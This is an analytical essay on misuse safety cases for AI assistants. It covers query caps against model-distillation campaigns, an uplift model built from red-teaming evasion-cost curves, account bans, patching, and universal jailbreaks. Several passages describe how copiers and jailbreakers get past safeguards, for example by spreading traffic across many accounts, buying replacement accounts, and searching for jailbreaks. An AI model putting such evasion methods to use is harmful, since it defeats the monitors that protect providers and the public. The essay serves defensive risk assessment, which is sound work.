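| People linked to Moonshot, and possibly others | 2 days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 |

The Zhipu figure covers one part of the operation and may be too low, because Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period. The last row counts only requests that matched the extraction pattern, so those accounts may have sent other requests too.

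If every account sent the average number of queries, a cap of 100 per account per day would have affected only the first two campaigns. The operation attributed to Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to keep up its peak rate under that cap. That would have been expensive but perhaps possible. In February, Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost.

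The averages also don't show how evenly the accounts split the traffic. If all 3,500 accounts sent 860 exchanges each on the peak day, a daily cap of 1,000 per account would have had no effect. If a tenth of them sent 90% of the traffic, they sent about 7,700 each, and the same cap would have cut the day's total by 78%. To choose a cap, a provider needs the distribution of exchanges per account, for honest customers as well as copiers.

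Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it names. It says it based its February attributions on network addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from partners who saw the same actors. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of copying American models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). That supports Anthropic's general claim but not its account counts. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

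How long a query cap delays someone copying a model depends on how many answers they need. At 100 queries a day on each of 24,000 accounts, they can collect 16 million answers in just under a week, or 100,000 in an hour. There may be no single number of answers that is enough for copying. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four copying methods with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries, and more answers did not reliably produce a more capable copy. With one method, the copy made with 10,000 queries was much worse than the one made with 1,000.

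A copier can also respond to a cap by dropping his least valuable queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes the number of calls a copier can make from the number of different prompts he has. A copier with more calls than prompts can repeat a question when the first answer is wrong. Under a cap, he might drop some of these repeats first and lose little. He can also buy answers that resellers have saved from other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. A cap on his own accounts doesn't limit these purchases.

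Controls that target copying seem to work better than flat caps. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the hidden reasoning copiers extracted to between a tenth and a hundredth of its former level, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. A flat cap would have to limit each account to about 86 queries a day to cut the peak traffic attributed to Alibaba to a tenth, and to fewer if the operators added accounts. A legitimate coding agent sending five requests a second would reach that cap in 17 seconds.

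OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders have not confirmed either company's figures. The figures also concern hidden reasoning, and someone copying a model can still train on its ordinary answers.

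Rate limits can help a provider find copiers even when they don't stop them. The three US agencies recommend looking for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. A copier with enough accounts can avoid this by keeping each one well below its limit. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none of these spread-out campaigns. A monitor that compared groups of accounts caught most of the simple ones, but it could not distinguish the campaigns from honest customers using several accounts to benchmark a model.

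## Putting the window into a safety case

Clymer and colleagues published the fullest example of a misuse safety case in May 2025. Their hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds less expected harm per year than a threshold the developer has chosen. To support this, the developer argues that the risk will stay below the threshold for at least another month, and that it can repair or restrict the assistant within a month of seeing the risk rise.

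### The inputs

Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk estimate with what they call an *uplift model*. The model covers novices who attempt one kind of attack. Novices here are people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year, *a* | Expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attempt, *D* | Expert judgement |
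| How long novices persist before giving up | Expert judgement |
| Success curve without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Success curve with an unguarded assistant | Expert judgement and tests of what the assistant can do |
| Requests a novice makes per day, *r* | Expert judgement and tests of what the assistant can do |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-teaming |

A success curve gives a novice's chance of having succeeded after a given number of days on the project.

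To measure the evasion time, the developer gives red-teamers a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent the project. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded assistant would give. Each red-teamer's results form an *evasion-cost curve*, which shows how many requests they got answered after a given amount of time. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

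Red-teamers who don't try hard would make the safeguards look better than they are. The hypothetical developer therefore pays bonuses for success, drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, and avoids hiring anyone who owns shares in the company. Red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often can't do, so in this respect the test errs toward overstating the risk.

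### Shifting the success curve

Let *x* be the number of requests a novice has had answered so far. With an unguarded assistant, this takes him *x*/*r* days. With safeguards, it takes him another *E*(*x*) days to evade them. If *U* is the success curve with the unguarded assistant and *G* the curve with the guarded one, then

*G*(*x*/*r* + *E*(*x*)) = *U*(*x*/*r*)

The novice has the same chance of success as he would with an unguarded assistant, but he reaches it *E*(*x*) days later. Suppose he would make two requests a day without safeguards, and evading them adds half a day to each request. Sixty requests then take 60 days instead of 30. If an unguarded assistant would have given him a 2% chance after 30 days, he now reaches that chance after 60.

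To get the annual risk, the developer averages the success curve over how long novices persist:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the success curve, and *f*(*t*) describes how many novices give up at each time *t*. The table shows the calculation with invented numbers, assuming that nobody succeeds within 15 days even with the unguarded assistant.

| Novices give up after | Share of novices | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with it guarded |
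|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 60 days | 20% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 120 days | 10% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.5% | 5% | 1.2% |

With ten attempts a year and £100 million of damage per success, the expected damage is £5 million a year without the assistant, £50 million with the unguarded assistant and £12 million with the guarded one. The guarded assistant therefore adds £7 million a year. If the threshold for added damage is £10 million a year, the developer can release it.

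The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant mistakenly uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant instead of the separate curve the paper defines for novices who have no assistant. With this formula, the risk without the assistant would be £50 million, and releasing the guarded assistant would appear to prevent £38 million of damage a year. The error is almost certainly a misprint, but a developer that copied the formula would find that every assistant passes, because safeguards never make novices faster.

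Even the correct formula can give a negative result. If each request took two days to get past the safeguards, a novice who persisted for 120 days would have about a 1% chance of success with the assistant and 3% without it. In practice he would stop using the assistant, so the developer should use whichever curve is higher.

The shape of the evasion-cost curve also matters. Suppose that a novice needs six days to find a universal jailbreak and then gets every answer immediately. The safeguards delay him by only six days, however many requests he makes. If we draw the success curve as straight lines between the points in the table, the annual risk is about £41 million, not much better than with no safeguards.

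Averaging the curves of different red-teamers can hide this problem. If half of all novices evade the safeguards without delay and the other half need a full day per request, the average is still half a day, but the risk is about £28 million instead of £12 million. The developer should therefore calculate the risk for each curve separately and average the results. Clymer and colleagues treat the evasion time as a random variable, which allows for such differences, but their equation doesn't show how to average over it.

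### How bans and patches enter

The hypothetical developer tests bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods the team couldn't try, such as using a stolen identity.

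Suppose a red-teamer gets 20 requests answered in five days and would have lost an account after every fourth one. He would need four replacement accounts to finish. If each takes three days to get, the bans add 12 days, and *E*(20) is 17 days instead of five. If a replacement instead costs $200 and arrives within an hour, the bans add at most four hours, and a novice with several thousand dollars could buy many accounts.

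The enforcement delay affects this result too. If the provider takes two days to ban a flagged account, the red-teamer, working at four answers a day, gets another eight from each account. He then needs only one replacement account, and *E*(20) falls from 17 days to eight. A test that counts each account as lost as soon as it is flagged would make the safeguards look about twice as strong as they are.

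Patching has a similar effect on the evasion time. The hypothetical developer retrains its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks that its classifiers caught, people posted online or bounty hunters reported. A red-teamer with a new jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next update, but the experts in the example believe a real novice would benefit from only three answers a day. The test therefore applies a patch after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first. If red-teamers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can give several of them variations of the same one and see how they fare once patching begins.

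A daily patch is faster than Anthropic expects to manage, as it estimates that adjusting its classifiers takes one to ten days. Suppose a novice needs five days to find each jailbreak and then gets three answers a day until it is patched. If the patch comes after one day, he gets one answer for every 1.7 days of searching. If it comes after ten days, he gets 30 answers from each jailbreak, or one for every four hours of searching. The developer also can't patch a jailbreak it hasn't noticed, so the test should include patches only for jailbreaks the developer would have noticed in real use.

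### When all the safeguards fail at once

The developer's estimate could suddenly become obsolete if someone published a universal jailbreak that the developer couldn't fix. Clymer and colleagues simulate this. Novices start their projects at random times, and from the day of the jailbreak, all of them progress as quickly as they would with an unguarded assistant. In the worked example, a novice who has spent 60 days with the guarded assistant has a 2% chance of success. If the jailbreak is published then, his chance reaches 8% after another 30 days instead of another 60.

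With the paper's example parameters, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer that responds within a month therefore has time to restrict access, even if it can't repair the safeguards. But Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The risk would cross the threshold sooner if it started closer to it or if novices needed less time.

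In the safety case, the month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, not when the jailbreak appears. If the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, the developer has to notice it within the first two. The developer might not notice in time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers.

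The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, and the uplift model uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant. If the guarded assistant in the worked example led twenty novices a year to try instead of ten, the risk would be £24 million. The assistant would then add £19 million a year, almost twice the threshold.

The paper's pseudo-code seems to contain another error. After the jailbreak, it takes the novice's chance of success from the unguarded curve, which already includes his earlier progress, and then adds his pre-jailbreak chance again. In the example, this would give him a 10% chance instead of 8%. If the program behind the published result has the same error, it overstates the risk, and reaching the threshold would take longer than three months.

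### Whether attackers gain from asking faster

The most doubtful assumption is that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. Novices in the laboratory trial averaged 23 prompts a day. Not every prompt gets a useful answer, but nothing in the trial suggests that novices stop benefiting after three answers a day.

Suppose a novice needs 90 days and 270 answers to complete a project, a universal jailbreak appears on the first day, and the developer ends access to it after 30 days. If he asks three questions a day, he has 90 answers by then and must evade the safeguards for the other 180. If he can ask all 270 in the first week, he already has every answer when access ends. He still needs the rest of the 90 days for laboratory work, so the risk may take just as long to cross the threshold, but the developer can no longer prevent that by ending access within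 a month.

The assumption is more reasonable for questions that come up only during the work. If 90 of the 270 questions come up one a day and he can ask the other 180 in advance, he has 210 answers after 30 days and needs 60 more. At half a day of evasion per question, the restored safeguards delay him by 30 days, compared with 90 days under the paper's assumption. How well a month-long response works therefore depends on how many questions an attacker can ask in advance.

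Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests per day at an upper bound, to be cautious. This is cautious in the patching test, because red-teamers get more answers before each patch, but in the equation it lowers the estimated risk. If the success curves stay the same but the novice makes six requests a day instead of two, he has to evade the safeguards three times as often to make the same progress, and the estimated risk falls from £12 million to £2 million. A cautious developer would therefore use a high number in the patching test and a low one in the equation.

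None of this covers the fast threats that Clymer and colleagues leave open.

### Why Anthropic gave no figure

Anthropic published its own argument in the same month and declined to estimate the risk. It said it could not base an estimate on solid real-world statistics because nobody had yet established that AI helps individuals build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adopted a "largely qualitative" standard, which required it to identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone build such a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way of those routes. It rejected stricter standards, such as guarding against every possible route, because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits.

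The worked example shows why Anthropic was reluctant. If the true number of attempts could be anywhere from one to 100 a year, and the damage per success anywhere from £10 million to £1 billion, the guarded assistant could add between £70,000 and £700 million of damage a year. A developer would learn almost nothing by comparing such a wide estimate with a £10 million threshold.

Part of the calculation is still useful, because the number of attempts and the damage cancel out when the developer compares two sets of safeguards. In the example, the safeguards remove 84% of the risk that the unguarded assistant would add, whatever those two inputs are. The developer could use the same method to check whether faster bans or faster patches would reduce the risk more.

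A qualitative argument can also hide how small risks add up. Anthropic considered publicly known universal jailbreaks the most likely problem and described six other routes, including privately found jailbreaks and stolen keys from exempt customers, as unlikely. If each of those six had an independent 5% chance of giving someone sustained access in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 26%.

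Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain uplift model is generally more helpful than none, but they warn that very cautious inputs could cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They see less need for a calculation when the red-teaming results are clear-cut. For example, if evading the safeguards takes more time than the assistant's answers would save, experts can see that without a formula.

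Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept the qualitative approach and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It also included some measurements, such as a trial in which participants with unguarded access to Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on plans for acquiring a bioweapon, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The ratio, 2.53, was just below the 2.8 at which Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards. But these scores don't measure the chance that a project succeeds, which an uplift model requires, and every plan in the trial contained critical failures, including those written with Claude's help.

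Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in August the company raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". He notes that these words have no strict definition, so readers can't tell how much the estimate changed. Outsiders can still challenge a qualitative argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding that risk from automated R&D, a separate category, was very low.

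### Risk models published since

As of October 2026, no major developer seems to have published a misuse safety case that uses its own delays in such a calculation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one related formula. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product calculated without AI, so AI can change all three factors. The paper also adjusts the result for how people get access to the model. Public access through the developer's service is the baseline, restricted access lowers the result, and making the model downloadable may raise it. But the formula has no separate term for time, so a developer would still need something like an evasion-cost curve to work out how much a faster ban reduces the chance of success.

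*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates a company's expected annual liability from jailbreaks. It has no figure for how often a jailbreak leads to the costly outcome, so it uses the overall prevalence of jailbreaks instead and calls the result illustrative. The probability that a jailbreak leads to that outcome depends partly on the exposure window.

Other work questions whether safety cases suit AI at all. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that researchers justified using them for AI by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record is weaker support for a misuse case because people who misuse AI look for ways around safeguards, so testing can't establish a failure rate as reliably as it can for an aircraft part.

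### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer of a misuse safety case should ask for evidence on each delay separately, because a good overall figure can hide a poor figure for one delay.

| Quantity | Evidence to ask for | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Staged misuse that the monitoring team doesn't know about | The staged attacks are easier to spot than real ones |
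| Enforcement delay | Times from flag to ban for this kind of misuse, including open cases | Automatic bans for spam dominate the average |
| Time lost to a ban | Attempts to get replacement accounts, and current prices for them | The team tried only legal methods |
| Patch time | Dates when each jailbreak first worked and when it stopped working on every platform | The developer starts the clock when it confirms the report |
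| Evasion time | Every red-teamer's curve for the current safeguards, including failures | The tests used older or stricter classifiers |
| Time to uplift | Trials that give novices different limits on the number of answers | The figure rests only on expert judgement |

Staged misuse is the most direct test of the exposure window. If the developer stages 29 attacks and ends all of them within five days, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the developer would end at least 90% of similar attacks that quickly. If even one attack lasts longer, 29 attacks are too few to support that claim. The exercise would also let the developer practise its response before release, which Clymer and colleagues recommend.

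Reviewers can get some evidence about evasion time from outside the company. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search for different models and subjects. If the search finds none, it gives a lower bound on the cost. For example, if 1,000 random attempts at $2 each all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in about 330 succeeds, so finding a jailbreak this way would cost at least $670 on average. An expert who doesn't search at random might find one for less, and the figure doesn't include the time then needed to get each answer.

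FAR.AI also found large differences between companies, and warns that an attacker who fails with one model could move to another. A reviewer should therefore ask which other models the developer included in its success curve without the assistant, because the more attackers can achieve with those models, the less risk the assistant adds.

Much of this evidence is available only inside the companies. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their general-purpose models, although customers could use these cases to argue that their own products are safe. In a review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to conduct independent risk assessments with third parties. An outside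 assessor with access to the account records could check the dates of flags, bans and patches without publishing details that would help attackers.
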